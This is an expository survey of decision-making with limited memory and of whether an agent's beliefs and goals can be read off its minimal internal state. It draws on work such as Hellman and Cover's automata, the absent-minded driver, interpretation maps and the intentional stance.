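The tally is the natural thing to store when memory is unlimited, but it is a poor use of limited memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) point out in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that an agent that counts the ones in a fixed number of readings must also count the readings. For five readings, this takes 21 states and gives an error of 0.058. With the same 21 states, Hellman and Cover's method could bring the long-run error below one in a trillion.

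Limited memory can make learning take prohibitively long. Suppose an agent has to learn a secret string of d bits. Each observation gives the agent a random set of positions and whether the number of ones there is odd or even. An agent that stores every observation and solves the resulting equations needs only about d observations, but it uses roughly d² bits of memory, even though the string itself is only d bits long. Berg and colleagues describe Raz's proof that an agent with less than d²/25 bits needs at least 2 to the power d/25 observations. For a string of 1,000 bits, an agent with less than 40,000 bits of memory would need at least about a trillion observations instead of about a thousand.

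### Clocks and coins

Hellman and Cover's limit holds only when the agent follows the same rule at every step. Cover had earlier described an agent with four memory states whose rule depends on a clock. Its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct. Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three.

In the box, Cover's agent would divide its readings into slowly lengthening blocks. It would test alternate blocks for unbroken runs of ones and of zeros, changing its guess only when a block passes its test. This takes two bits of memory, one for the guess and one for whether the current run is still unbroken. If the hidden bit is 1, all-ones blocks keep turning up, but all-zeros blocks become so rare that only finitely many ever occur. Berg and colleagues regard this as a reason not to give the agent a clock that isn't counted as part of its memory. An agent that kept its own count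 of n readings would need about log₂ n bits, which grows without limit.

Randomness in deciding whether to leave an end state can substitute for memory. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that the memory saved can be arbitrarily large. For any number of states, there are problems in which every deterministic agent with that many states does hardly better than chance, while a randomized agent with two states almost never errs.

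For example, suppose a production line makes a faulty part either once in a thousand or once in a million, and an agent with two memory states, "bad line" and "good line", has to say which. It moves to "bad" after a fault. If it always moves back after the next sound part, it will say "good" almost all the time, even on a bad line. If it never moves back, it will end up saying "bad" forever, even on a good line. But if it moves back with a probability of about 1 in 32,000 after each sound part, its error is about 3% on either line. On a bad line, more faults usually arrive before it leaves "bad". On a good line, it spends about 32,000 parts in "bad" for every million in "good". A deterministic agent could do this by counting sound parts since the last fault, but it would need thousands of memory states.

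For any one problem, though, Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that a deterministic agent needs only a fixed number of extra bits to match the best random one, however large the memory. In the box, it needs less than one extra bit. A plain counter with four states has an error of exactly 1/17, which random agents with three states can approach but not reach. A counter with six states matches the limit for random agents with four.

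The case for randomness is also weaker if the hidden bit can change by itself, because an agent that rarely leaves its end states will be slow to notice the change. Monte and Said (2010) found in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory* that the best symmetric rule for a changing state may be deterministic.

### The absent-minded driver

Randomness can help even when there is nothing to learn. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who must take the second motorway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has gone by.

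Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, the expected payoff is 1.25. If the probability of continuing is p, the payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The coin has to be tossed at the exits, because tossing it before setting out only chooses between two fixed plans, and the average of their payoffs can't exceed the better one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell's work of 1957, that randomising during the task can beat every fixed plan only if the agent can pass through the same state of knowledge twice in one run. The two-button robot that kept pressing the same button returns to the same state of knowledge after each press. If it tosses a coin before each press, it will open the door after four presses on average.

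Limited memory also complicates the driver's beliefs. Under the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so on arriving at an exit, it seems reasonable to assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. But a driver with this belief who reconsiders the plan would want to continue with probability 1/3, not 2/3, even though the plan anticipated everything that has happened. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that these are not inconsistent.

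Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if the driver treats the two exits as choices by separate selves. Suppose the driver takes as given that the other self continues with probability 2/3. Continuing from the first exit is then worth 2, so continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

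### Finding the best small controller

A finite-state controller is a policy run by a machine with finitely many memory states. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited horizon. Fixing the number of memory states makes the search for a good policy more manageable, but it is still hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) reviews the results for different kinds of controller. Finding the best deterministic controller is NP-hard, even if the world is fully visible and the difficulty comes only from the controller's limited size.

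Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best controller is NP-hard even for a random controller with no memory and no observations, which draws every action from the same fixed probabilities. Their proof turns a graph problem into a control problem. For a cube, each action moves the agent to the corner it names, and the agent is penalized if that corner is the one it already occupies or one next to it. If it chooses equally among all eight corners, it is penalized half the time. If it chooses equally among four corners, no two of them adjacent, it is penalized a quarter of the time, which is the lowest possible rate. In general, this minimum rate determines the size of the largest set of points in the graph with no two adjacent, and finding that size is known to be NP-hard.

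A blind controller that doesn't use randomness is trivial to optimise, because there are only as many candidates as actions. Randomised controllers can do much better, but their best probabilities may involve square roots. These can't always be written exactly as fractions and checked, which is the usual way to show that a problem is in NP. Vlassis and colleagues show that proving this problem is in NP would settle long-standing questions about comparing sums of square roots.

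Uncertainty about the environment makes many finite-controller problems harder. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to do well in the worst of several possible environments. Many problems that are NP-complete for one environment then become as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

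### When a short window is enough

These results describe the worst cases. In many worlds, observations keep revealing the hidden state, so old ones soon stop mattering. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi made this precise in 2022 for POMDPs in which the gap between two beliefs' predictions about the next observation is always at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the beliefs. In the box, if the agent holds the bit, that fraction is 0.6. For example, beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4 that the bit is 1 give probabilities of 0.74 and 0.44 that the next reading is a 1.

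Under this condition, two agents that start with different beliefs and see the same observations come to agree, a property called filter stability. Suppose one agent starts at even odds and the other starts 99% sure that the bit is 1. After readings with six more zeros than ones, the first agent's probability that the bit is 1 is 0.0002 and the second's is 0.024. An agent can therefore keep only a window of its most recent actions and observations, assume some standard belief at the start of the window, and usually end up close to the right belief. Golowich and colleagues showed that the window need only grow with the logarithm of the number of hidden states, the length of the task and the accuracy required. The window has to be longer if observations are less informative, but the result assumes nothing about how the hidden state changes.

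The condition fails in the maze where a sign at the start shows which way the treasure lies. In the corridor, the agent observes the same things whichever way the sign pointed, so the window has to include the sign.

Even where the condition holds, the window is accurate only on average. After a hundred ones followed by five zeros, the full record makes it practically certain that the bit is 1, but the last five readings alone make it 99.9% likely that the bit is 0. Such records are rare, but the guarantee for approximate information states requires small errors after every history, so it doesn't apply here.

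Bovy and colleagues prove that finding an exactly optimal plan over a limited horizon is PSPACE-hard, as for POMDPs in general, even if the agent sees the true state half the time. Their proof depends on runs in which the agent never sees the true state. Over 20 steps, this happens in about one run in a million, so an agent that needs only near-optimal performance can ignore such runs. If the agent always sees either the true state or nothing, the exact problem is only NP-complete. An optimal agent then needs to remember only the last state it saw, when it saw it and the current time.

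A window uses many memory states for the accuracy it gives. In the box, a window of five readings has 32 possible contents and an error of 0.058, about the same as the limit for three states. But it reaches that accuracy after five readings, and the designer doesn't have to search for an update rule.

### Histories that a limited agent cannot tell apart

In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) studies how much of the world's detail matters to agents with small memories, rather than how well those agents can perform. Nixon fixes a family of controllers, such as all those with at most m memory states, and a deadline T. Two observation sequences of the same length are equivalent if every controller in the family would have the same probabilities for its remaining observations after either one.

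Nixon proves that grouping equivalent sequences gives the smallest history-based model that reproduces everything these controllers could observe, and that this model is unique up to the names of its states. The argument follows the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

Nixon's results for Tiger, a standard test problem much like the long form of the box, show how the grouping depends on the agent. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen for it, with some error, or open a door, which restarts the problem. For a deadline of ten steps, a model needs 56 classes to serve every deterministic controller that has one memory state and no clock. Such a controller repeats one action forever. If it always listens, only the tally matters, and there are 55 combinations of step and tally before the deadline. The 56th class contains all the complete sequences, after which nothing more happens.

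If the controllers may also use a clock, the number rises to 1,024, and no two sequences merge before the deadline. A controller with a clock can open a door at one step and listen at the next, which makes everything it heard before the door opened irrelevant. Nixon's histories contain only observations, so the order of what the agent heard now matters. An agent that remembered when it last opened a door could use the tally of what it has heard since then. More memory can have the same effect as a clock. With a deadline of four steps, controllers with one memory state and no clock require 11 classes, and adding either a clock or a second memory state raises this to 16.

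Randomness can also reveal differences between histories. Nixon constructs two histories that look the same to any controller that always takes action A or always takes action B. A controller that chooses between A and B by coin toss sometimes takes both actions, and its observations can then differ between the two histories.

The classes describe the world that these agents could encounter, not the memory they hold. In Tiger, a simulator that works for every controller with one memory state has to track 56 classes, even though those controllers remember nothing. For controllers with a clock, the grouped model exactly preserves any score that depends only on observations and actions. The guarantee is much weaker for rewards that depend on hidden facts, such as which door the tiger is behind. The grouped model also doesn't necessarily save computation. For one ten-step task in Tiger, planning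 with it took about 20 minutes, compared with about a second for the original model.

### When an agent has stopped changing

The number of states an agent needs can also fall during its lifetime. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) uses this to define when a learning agent has converged. A bounded agent in this paper has finitely many internal states. Its state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as the weights of a neural network, so learning is one kind of state update.

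One definition of convergence uses the smallest number of states that could produce the agent's behaviour from a given time onward, whatever might still happen in its environment. The behaviour has converged when this number can no longer fall. An agent that waits ten steps and then repeats one action forever needs eleven states at the start and one fewer after each step, until it needs only one after the tenth. An agent that alternates between two actions forever always needs two states, so it has converged from the start even though its action keeps changing.

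This definition depends on the environment, because it counts only events that can occur there. Several different machines may tie for smallest, as with the compatible histories in imitation learning, but the definition of convergence uses only their size. Abel and colleagues also require the update to be deterministic, so Hellman and Cover's three-state agent qualifies only if it receives its coin tosses as observations.

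Under a separate definition, an agent's performance has converged when it can change only if the agent's internal state changes. If an agent returns to an earlier internal state and does better or worse than before, its state leaves out something that affects its performance.

### Quantum memory

All these minimums assume a classical memory, in which any two states are perfectly distinguishable. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* shows that an agent with a quantum memory can sometimes behave in exactly the same way using less memory.

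An agent with two possible actions that repeats its last action with probability 0.6, and otherwise switches, has to remember that action, which takes 1 bit of classical memory. But the two memory states lead to similar behaviour, so keeping them perfectly distinct stores more information than the agent needs to generate its future actions. A quantum memory can store them as two overlapping states that no measurement can reliably tell apart. The overlap reduces the entropy of the memory to about 0.08 bits.

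The saving can also change which of two strategies needs more memory. Suppose a second agent switches with probability 0.05 after its first action and 0.15 after its second. It takes the first action three quarters of the time, so its classical memory has an entropy of 0.81 bits, less than the first agent's. But its past and future behaviour share 0.44 bits of information, and the paper proves that no memory, classical or quantum, can hold less than that. With quantum memory, the second agent therefore needs more than the first.

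Causal states are still the right way to group histories by their futures, but they are the smallest memory only among classical machines. According to the paper, researchers have proved only in a few cases that a quantum memory is the smallest possible, so the true minimum for a given strategy is often unknown.

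## Can beliefs be read off the minimal state?

If an agent's minimal state is unique apart from the names of its states, it seems a natural place to look for the agent's beliefs. Two researchers who describe a network's workings differently could still agree on its minimal state. If each state carried exactly one belief, they could also agree on what the agent believed at any moment. This requires some way to match states to beliefs, because a state is a physical condition, such as a counter standing at 3, and a belief is a set of probabilities, such as 98.5% that the hidden bit is 1.

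### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives conditions for interpreting a machine's internal states as beliefs. A machine here is anything whose internal state changes in response to inputs. An observer proposes a model and an interpretation map ψ. The model specifies a hidden variable and the probabilities with which it changes and produces inputs. The map attributes beliefs to each internal state z by giving a probability ψ(h | z) for every value h of the hidden variable. The interpretation is consistent if these beliefs always change as Bayes' rule requires.

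When the hidden variable never changes, consistency means that whenever an input o can take the machine from state z to state z′,

ψ(h | z) × P(o | h) = P(o | z) × ψ(h | z′)

The model supplies P(o | h), and P(o | z) is the probability of the input according to the belief assigned to z. Dividing both sides by P(o | z) gives Bayes' rule, where the posterior is the belief assigned to the new state. If the hidden variable can change, the left side becomes the probability that the next hidden value is h and the input is o.

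One of their examples is a counter that works like the tally d in the box. The hidden variable is the bit, readings are right 80% of the time, and ψ assigns probability 4ᵈ/(1 + 4ᵈ) to the bit being 1. Suppose the counter is at d = 1 and the next reading is a 1. The left side of the equation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On the right, the probability of reading a 1 is 0.68 and the new belief is 0.941, and their product is also 0.64. The equation also holds for every other tally and reading.

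If a belief gives an input zero probability and that input arrives anyway, both sides of the consistency equation are zero, so the new state can carry any belief. Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state machine that starts undecided between two values and becomes certain of whichever one its first input indicates. If a later input contradicts that belief, the machine changes state at random, and the interpretation is still consistent.

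### One counter, many beliefs

The equation involves only the machine's own transitions and the observer's model. It doesn't mention the process that actually produces the inputs, because Virgo and colleagues want to allow for beliefs that are consistent but wrong. As a result, the same counter supports many interpretations. An observer can choose any accuracy for the readings and find beliefs to match:

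| Accuracy that the observer's model gives to a reading | Belief that the bit is 1 at d = 1 | Belief that the bit is 1 at d = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.985 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.964 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.015 |

With an accuracy of 0.5, readings carry no information and the belief never changes. Every machine has a trivial interpretation of this kind, which assigns the same belief to all its states. With an accuracy of 0.2, each 1 counts as evidence that the bit is 0. The observer can also choose the starting belief. If the odds at d = 0 are 3 to 1 instead of even, the odds at every other tally are three times as high too.

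The observer can also choose the hidden variable. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts ones and zeros separately. An observer can read it as estimating a coin's unknown bias, anywhere from 0 to 1, or as deciding which of two known biases the coin has. Suppose it has counted 30 ones and 27 zeros. On the first reading, if all biases were equally likely at the start, the machine assigns probability 0.525 to the next digit being a 1. On the second, if the two possible biases are 0.8 and 0.2, it assigns 0.791, because only the difference between the counts matters.

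An observer can even interpret any deterministic machine as always certain of a hidden variable's value. The hidden variable can be a copy of the machine's state that responds to the same inputs. The interpretation map then assigns to each state the belief, with probability 1, that the copy is in that state, and the equation holds automatically.

Still, not every way of assigning beliefs to a machine's states is consistent. Virgo and colleagues show that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other after any input, it has only constant interpretations, in which every state carries the same belief. For a given state and a possible input, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior, so every state that might come next must carry that same belief. This holds however small the transition probabilities are, so even a finite counter with a one-in-a-trillion chance at each step of jumping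 to any of its values would have only constant interpretations.

The plain counter with a limited number of memory states fails for a different reason. At its upper end, another reading of 1 leaves the counter in the same state, so that reading can't change the belief assigned to the state. If readings of a fixed bit are 80% accurate, a new reading changes any belief except certainty. No later reading can reduce certainty, so the counter would have to be certain of the same value in all its states. An observer therefore can't interpret this counter as doing exact Bayesian inference about the bit. Virgo and colleagues expect similar equations to exist for approximate inference, which is what such a counter performs.

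Much of this freedom comes from the choice of model. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) shows that once the model is fixed, the possible beliefs and their Bayesian updates form a machine. Another machine tracks those beliefs if its states map to them so that each state change matches the Bayesian update. The means and covariances in a Kalman filter track beliefs in this way.

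The minimal state doesn't determine which hidden variable underlies the observations. This is true even of a causal state, which does determine what to expect of future observations.

### Controllers as models

Control theorists have a separate reason to expect something like beliefs in a successful system. The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham stated for linear systems in 1976, holds roughly that a controller can cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a model of whatever causes them.

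Suppose waves push a floating platform up, leave it alone, push it down and leave it alone again, in a four-step cycle. A stabiliser keeps the platform level by pushing the opposite way. A lamp on a nearby buoy switches between red and green after each cycle, so the environment has eight states, but the stabiliser needs only four. Each state of the environment corresponds to one state of the stabiliser, and this correspondence holds over time. In this sense the stabiliser is a simplified copy of its environment.

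Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind a general version of the result:

- The environment runs by itself and disturbs a plant (here the platform), which the controller can fully observe and act on.
- The system eventually reaches its target and stays there.
- Once at the target, the controller runs through its states without reacting to the plant.
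- From then on, the state of the environment determines the state of everything else.

They find the last assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they prove only that the controller models the whole settled system, including itself. The third assumption is also strong, because a controller that faces random noise has to keep reacting to it.

Baltieri and colleagues derive beliefs from this kind of model by using the correspondence in reverse, going from the stabiliser's state to the possible states of the environment. When the stabiliser is pushing down, the environment must be pushing up, with the lamp either red or green. They treat the set of these two possible states as the stabiliser's belief, without assigning probabilities, and prove that the belief changes according to a version of Bayes' rule for possibilities.

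These beliefs are unusually simple. The sets for different controller states never overlap, and observations don't affect the updates, because the stabiliser runs like a clock once the platform is level. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that this is one of possibly many interpretations of the controller.

Several of the same researchers later removed most of the assumptions. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever a deterministic agent can keep itself and its surroundings within conditions that an observer counts as good, the observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs are again sets of possibilities. They update consistently and always imply that conditions are good.

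For example, a heater raises a room's temperature by one degree per step while it is on, and the room loses one degree per step while it is off. The heater switches off when its sensor reports 22 degrees and on when it reports 18 or less. An observer who wants the room to stay between 18 and 22 degrees can read the heater as believing that the temperature is 18 to 21 when it is on and 19 to 22 when it is off. When it switches off, the sensor has just reported 22, so an ideal reasoner would know the exact temperature. Virgo and colleagues allow for this difference by letting an agent forget, meaning its new belief can include more possibilities than the evidence leaves open.

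The beliefs depend on what the observer counts as good. Someone who accepts anything from 10 to 22 degrees can read the same heater, when it is on, as believing the temperature is 10 to 21. The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so the theorem applies to it, but it has only one state and therefore one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with every clue. Their theorem covers both, so good control alone doesn't show that an agent has beliefs worth studying.

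### A perfect predictor's expectations

Each of the environment's causal states comes with definite predictions, but these don't remove the observer's choices, because an agent whose memory matches the causal states may predict differently. In the box, d = 3 means that the next reading will be a 1 with probability 0.791, which is what someone who knew exactly how the box works would expect. An agent that thought readings were right only 60% of the time could keep the same tally, so its memory would match the causal states one for one. But at d = 3 it would be only 77% confident that the bit is 1, when the correct figure is 98.5%.

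This matters most when an agent is mistaken. Levine describes a pizza-delivery drone whose map labels a highway as its destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The environment's causal states would correctly distinguish the highway from the customer's door, but they would not reveal the drone's false belief, because they describe only the environment.

In their later paper on environment, agent and joint models, Baltieri and colleagues leave for future work the question of which beliefs to attribute to a trained AI system. They suggest that researchers could look for beliefs an agent might have about itself or its interaction with the environment, as well as beliefs about the environment alone.

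### What merging does to confidence

The minimal state of the agent's own behaviour belongs to the agent and reflects its mistakes. But it keeps only the distinctions that affect what the agent does, so it may leave out the agent's confidence. In the short form of the box, an agent that bets on the more frequent value ends with two states, "more ones" and "more zeros". The first covers both d = 3, where the belief should be 0.985, and d = 1, where it should be 0.8.

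No single number for the merged state satisfies the consistency equation. If the agent has read two ones and then reads a third, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.985 that the bit is 1. If it has read a 1 and a 0 and then reads a 1, the probability is 0.8. Both histories lead to the state "more ones". Someone who knew only that the agent was in this state could reasonably estimate the probability as 0.896, the average over the histories that lead there. But that isn't the correct belief after any of those histories.

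More generally, suppose a larger machine reduces to a smaller one by merging states, so that the two machines stay matched after every input. A belief assignment on the larger machine carries over to the smaller one exactly when all the states merged together have the same belief. Otherwise, some state of the smaller machine would need two different beliefs. When the merged states do share a belief, the state that replaces them can take it. The equation still holds because every transition of the smaller machine corresponds to a transition of the larger one, and the belief before the transition is the same in both machines, as is the belief after it.

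The machine that counts ones and zeros separately reduces in this way to the counter that stores only the difference. Beliefs about which of two biases the coin has can still be recovered from the counter, because they depend only on the difference. Beliefs about an unknown bias can't be, since three ones and no zeros give the same difference as 30 ones and 27 zeros, but the expected probability of another one is 0.8 in the first case and 0.525 in the second.

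Conversely, Virgo and colleagues point out that an interpretation of the smaller machine always gives one for the larger machine, since each state of the larger machine can take the belief of the corresponding state in the smaller one. Minimising a machine therefore never creates an interpretation that the original lacked, though it can destroy one.

Beliefs are easier to read off merged states when they are sets of possibilities, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. For example, an observer can read "more ones" as the belief that the tally is 1 or 3. This belief is true and consistent, but it no longer indicates how confident the agent should be.

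The agent may still have had that confidence. An agent that stores the full tally until it bets has the same minimal behavioural state as one that stores only the two final states, so a researcher who studied only that state would miss any confidence that the bets never reveal.

### What the beliefs are about

The two final states do support an exact belief about which value came up more often in the three readings, rather than about the bit itself. After a first reading of 1, the probability that ones will be the majority is 0.84. After a second reading, that probability is 1 if both were ones and 0.5 if there was one of each. After the third reading, the agent is certain. An observer could therefore describe the agent as unsure about the hidden bit or as certain about the majority, and its bets would be the same either way.

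Agents that predict equally well can differ in the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob each model two readings from the box. Alice's model has a hidden bit that each reading matches with 80% probability. Bob's model instead treats the first reading as a fair coin toss and the second as matching the first with probability 0.68. Both models give the same probability to every pair of readings. Yet after a first reading of 1, Alice is 80% sure of her hidden variable, while Bob is completely sure of his, because it is the first reading.

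Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable translates into Bob's terms, whatever hidden variable he uses. They assume that both agents give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, and that the sets are independent given either agent's hidden variable. They prove that Bob's variable is then guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if each set of observations determines Alice's variable by itself. They call a variable a natural latent if the two sets are independent given that variable and each set determines it by itself.

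The condition is enough because Alice's variable can be computed from either set of observations, and the two sets are independent once the value of Bob's variable is fixed. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's variable has a single value for each value of Bob's, which means that his determines hers. The condition is also necessary because Bob could always use either set of observations as his hidden variable, as he did with the first reading. If his variable has to determine Alice's even then, each set must determine it.

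Two single readings of the box have no exact natural latent. All four pairs of readings can occur, so the only variables that can be determined from either reading alone are constants, and a constant can't explain why the readings tend to agree. With more readings, the hidden bit is very nearly a natural latent. The average uncertainty about it falls from 0.72 bits after one reading to about 0.0017 bits after 25. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for such errors. For two batches of 25 readings, it implies that any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches must determine the hidden bit to within about 0.003 bits.

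They give the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as another example. Any moderately large portion of the gas is enough to measure the temperature precisely, and given the temperature, distant portions are almost independent of each other. Two agents who predict the gas equally well should therefore both have something that corresponds to temperature, even if they describe it differently.

Where natural latents exist, they make the observer's choice of hidden variable less arbitrary, but the guarantee requires the two agents to make the same predictions. An agent that thinks readings are right only 60% of the time expects two readings to match with probability 0.52, while Alice expects 0.68, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two of them. The guarantee is therefore least useful for finding false beliefs. It also covers only which variables can be translated, not how confident an agent is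 about their values.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Observing an agent make more varied choices can reveal more about its beliefs, but interpreting those choices depends on knowing what the agent wants. These examples may be ambiguous because the agents do so little. If the odds vary, the agent must distinguish d = 1 from d = 3, and its choices begin to show how confident it is. At d = 1, an agent that trusts readings at 80% should accept a bet that requires 78% confidence, while one that trusts them at 75% should decline. But a cautious agent that trusts readings at 80% might also decline, and Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world-model with a goal.

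More varied inputs can also rule out many interpretations. Suppose the counter also receives readings from a second sensor, and each one moves it by two steps instead of one. A consistent interpretation must then treat a reading from the second sensor as worth two from the first. If the first sensor is 80% accurate, the second must be 94% accurate, and if the first is 75% accurate, the second must be 90% accurate. The observer can still choose the accuracy of the first sensor, but that choice determines the accuracy of the second.

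Virgo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that facts outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for, might determine which interpretation is correct. Their 2025 paper also considers scoring interpretations numerically, or giving priority to the goal of continuing to exist, as some theories of biology do. Mistaken designs would still be a problem, because a designer can intend a counter to represent one thing but build it to respond to another.

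Examining an agent's internal mechanism can reveal confidence that doesn't affect its behaviour. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a belief inside a transformer, and its predictions changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than an interpretation map alone because it shows that the network's output depends on the belief. But they had designed the source of the data, so they knew which hidden states to look for, whereas in an unfamiliar network they would have had to choose which ones to look for.

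Training may narrow that choice. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) examines networks trained to predict the next token in data that several kinds of model can generate. These models use ordinary hidden states, quantum states, or more general "post-quantum" states. Across different architectures, the networks' activations matched the beliefs of whichever kind of model needed the fewest dimensions. Researchers could therefore start by looking for the beliefs of the lowest-dimensional model. Those beliefs may not concern the hidden states that actually produced the data, so a search for probabilities over those states could miss the representation the network uses.

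## Can goals be read off the minimal state?

The environment's causal states are the same for every agent in it, so they can't show what any one agent wants. In the box example, someone who hopes the bit is 1 and someone who hopes it is 0 need the same tally to predict the readings.

A state built around reward depends on a goal, but it reveals only which distinctions matter to that goal. The machine that its owner runs and repairs had four groups of states: new, worn, failing and broken. A saboteur whose rewards are the owner's with the sign reversed would have the same four groups, because bisimulation compares rewards only for equality, and equal rewards stay equal when their signs change. We can tell from the groups that the colour of the lamp matters to neither person, but not which of them wants the machine to work.

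The minimal state of the agent's own behaviour comes with the action the agent takes in each state, so it does reflect what the agent wants, but mixed with what the agent believes. An agent that always bets on 1 needs only one state, whether it is certain that the bit is 1, has no use for a win on 0, or doesn't care about winning at all.

### Machines that count as agents

Interpretation maps, as described so far, cover machines that draw conclusions but don't act on them. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added actions and a goal. An observer proposes a POMDP, including its rewards, and a map ψ that assigns a belief about the hidden state to each internal state m of the machine. These beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires, allowing for the effects that the POMDP gives to the machine's own actions. The machine must also act optimally for the beliefs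 assigned to it:

action in state m = π*(ψ(m))

Here π*(b) is the best action in the proposed POMDP for an agent with belief b. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine together with the POMDP, so a machine is an agent only under an interpretation.

They use a problem that Sondik solved in 1978 to show that such machines exist. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1, updates it by fixed formulas, and takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. If an observer reads the number as the probability of one of two hidden states, the formulas match Bayes' rule and the threshold matches Sondik's optimal policy.

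The observer has a lot of freedom in choosing the POMDP, because the machine never receives the POMDP's rewards and the POMDP need not resemble the machine's real surroundings. For example, a counter that bets on 1 whenever the tally d is positive counts both as an agent that thinks readings are right 80% of the time and wants to win, and as an agent that thinks they are right only 20% of the time and wants to lose. On the second interpretation, the agent is 80% sure at d = 1 that the bit is 0, so betting on 1 gives it the best chance of losing.

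The goal also depends on what an observer takes the beliefs to be about. If the observer interprets the final states "more ones" and "more zeros" as certainty about which reading came up more often, the goal has to change from matching the bit to naming that reading.

### Attributing a goal and a world together

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper leaves out internal states and considers only behaviour, meaning the probability that a system would take each action after every possible sequence of observations. Two machines with the same minimal behavioural state therefore count as the same system.

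An observer can attribute a goal to the system by attributing a teleo-environment to it. This is an imagined environment that receives actions, returns observations, and produces a signal at each step marking success or no success. The system never sees the signal. Its attributed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible, and the attribution is permissible if no other policy would do better than the system's own in that environment.

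The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and the signal represents its goal, regardless of the system's true environment. Beliefs and goals are hard to separate because the signal is one of the imagined environment's outputs, and its probability can depend on everything that has happened so far. An observer who varies the goal therefore also varies the imagined environment.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. If success is impossible, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. A stricter observer could require a teleo-environment in which the system's own policy is the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that such a teleo-environment exists exactly when the system is deterministic.

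For a deterministic system, one can construct an environment that sends random observations and produces a success with probability 3/4 at each step, until the agent takes an action the system would not have taken. After that, no further success is possible. The system is certain to succeed eventually. A policy that departs from it on the first action gets only one chance and fails a quarter of the time, and one that departs on the second action fails one time in 16. The chance of success at each step has to be less than 1, because if success were guaranteed at some step, the agent could do anything afterwards and the system's policy would no longer be the only optimal one.

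A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal. Its behaviour is a weighted mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them is at least as likely to succeed. In the box, for example, an agent that bets by tossing a coin can't do better than both an agent that always bets on 1 and one that always bets on 0.

An observer can therefore describe a clock as an agent that believes success will become impossible if it ever does anything but tick. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a challenge for anyone who hopes to distinguish agents from other systems by behaviour alone. They doubt that such an explanation would often be useful, and Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. But the framework of McGregor and colleagues doesn't yet provide a way to rank the attributions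 it permits.

### Updating on not having succeeded

An attribution that fits an agent now should lead to one that fits it after its next observation. McGregor and colleagues show that Bayes' rule needs a change for this to work. Suppose an agent's first step has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and leading to environment X, and otherwise fails and leads to environment Y. The agent can't tell which has happened, and must now choose between action A, which succeeds in X, and action B, which succeeds in Y.

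Choosing A gives a 0.9 chance of at least one success overall, because A helps only an agent that has already succeeded. Choosing B makes success certain. The optimal agent therefore chooses B, although it is probably in X. A would look better to an observer who updated the agent's belief by Bayes' rule and kept the goal of succeeding at some point from now on.

To explain B, the observer can update the belief on two pieces of information: the agent's observation and the agent not having succeeded yet. The agent never received the second piece of information, which is probably false, but updating on it leaves the agent certain of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They prove that for an agent without limits on its memory or computation, an attribution updated this way always fits the agent's later behaviour.

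The observer can also keep Bayes' rule by changing the imagined environment so that success can come only once. The agent then correctly believes that it is in X with probability 0.9, but it has nothing left to gain there. So the choice of B is consistent with either a false belief and a simple goal or an accurate belief and a goal that depends on the past.

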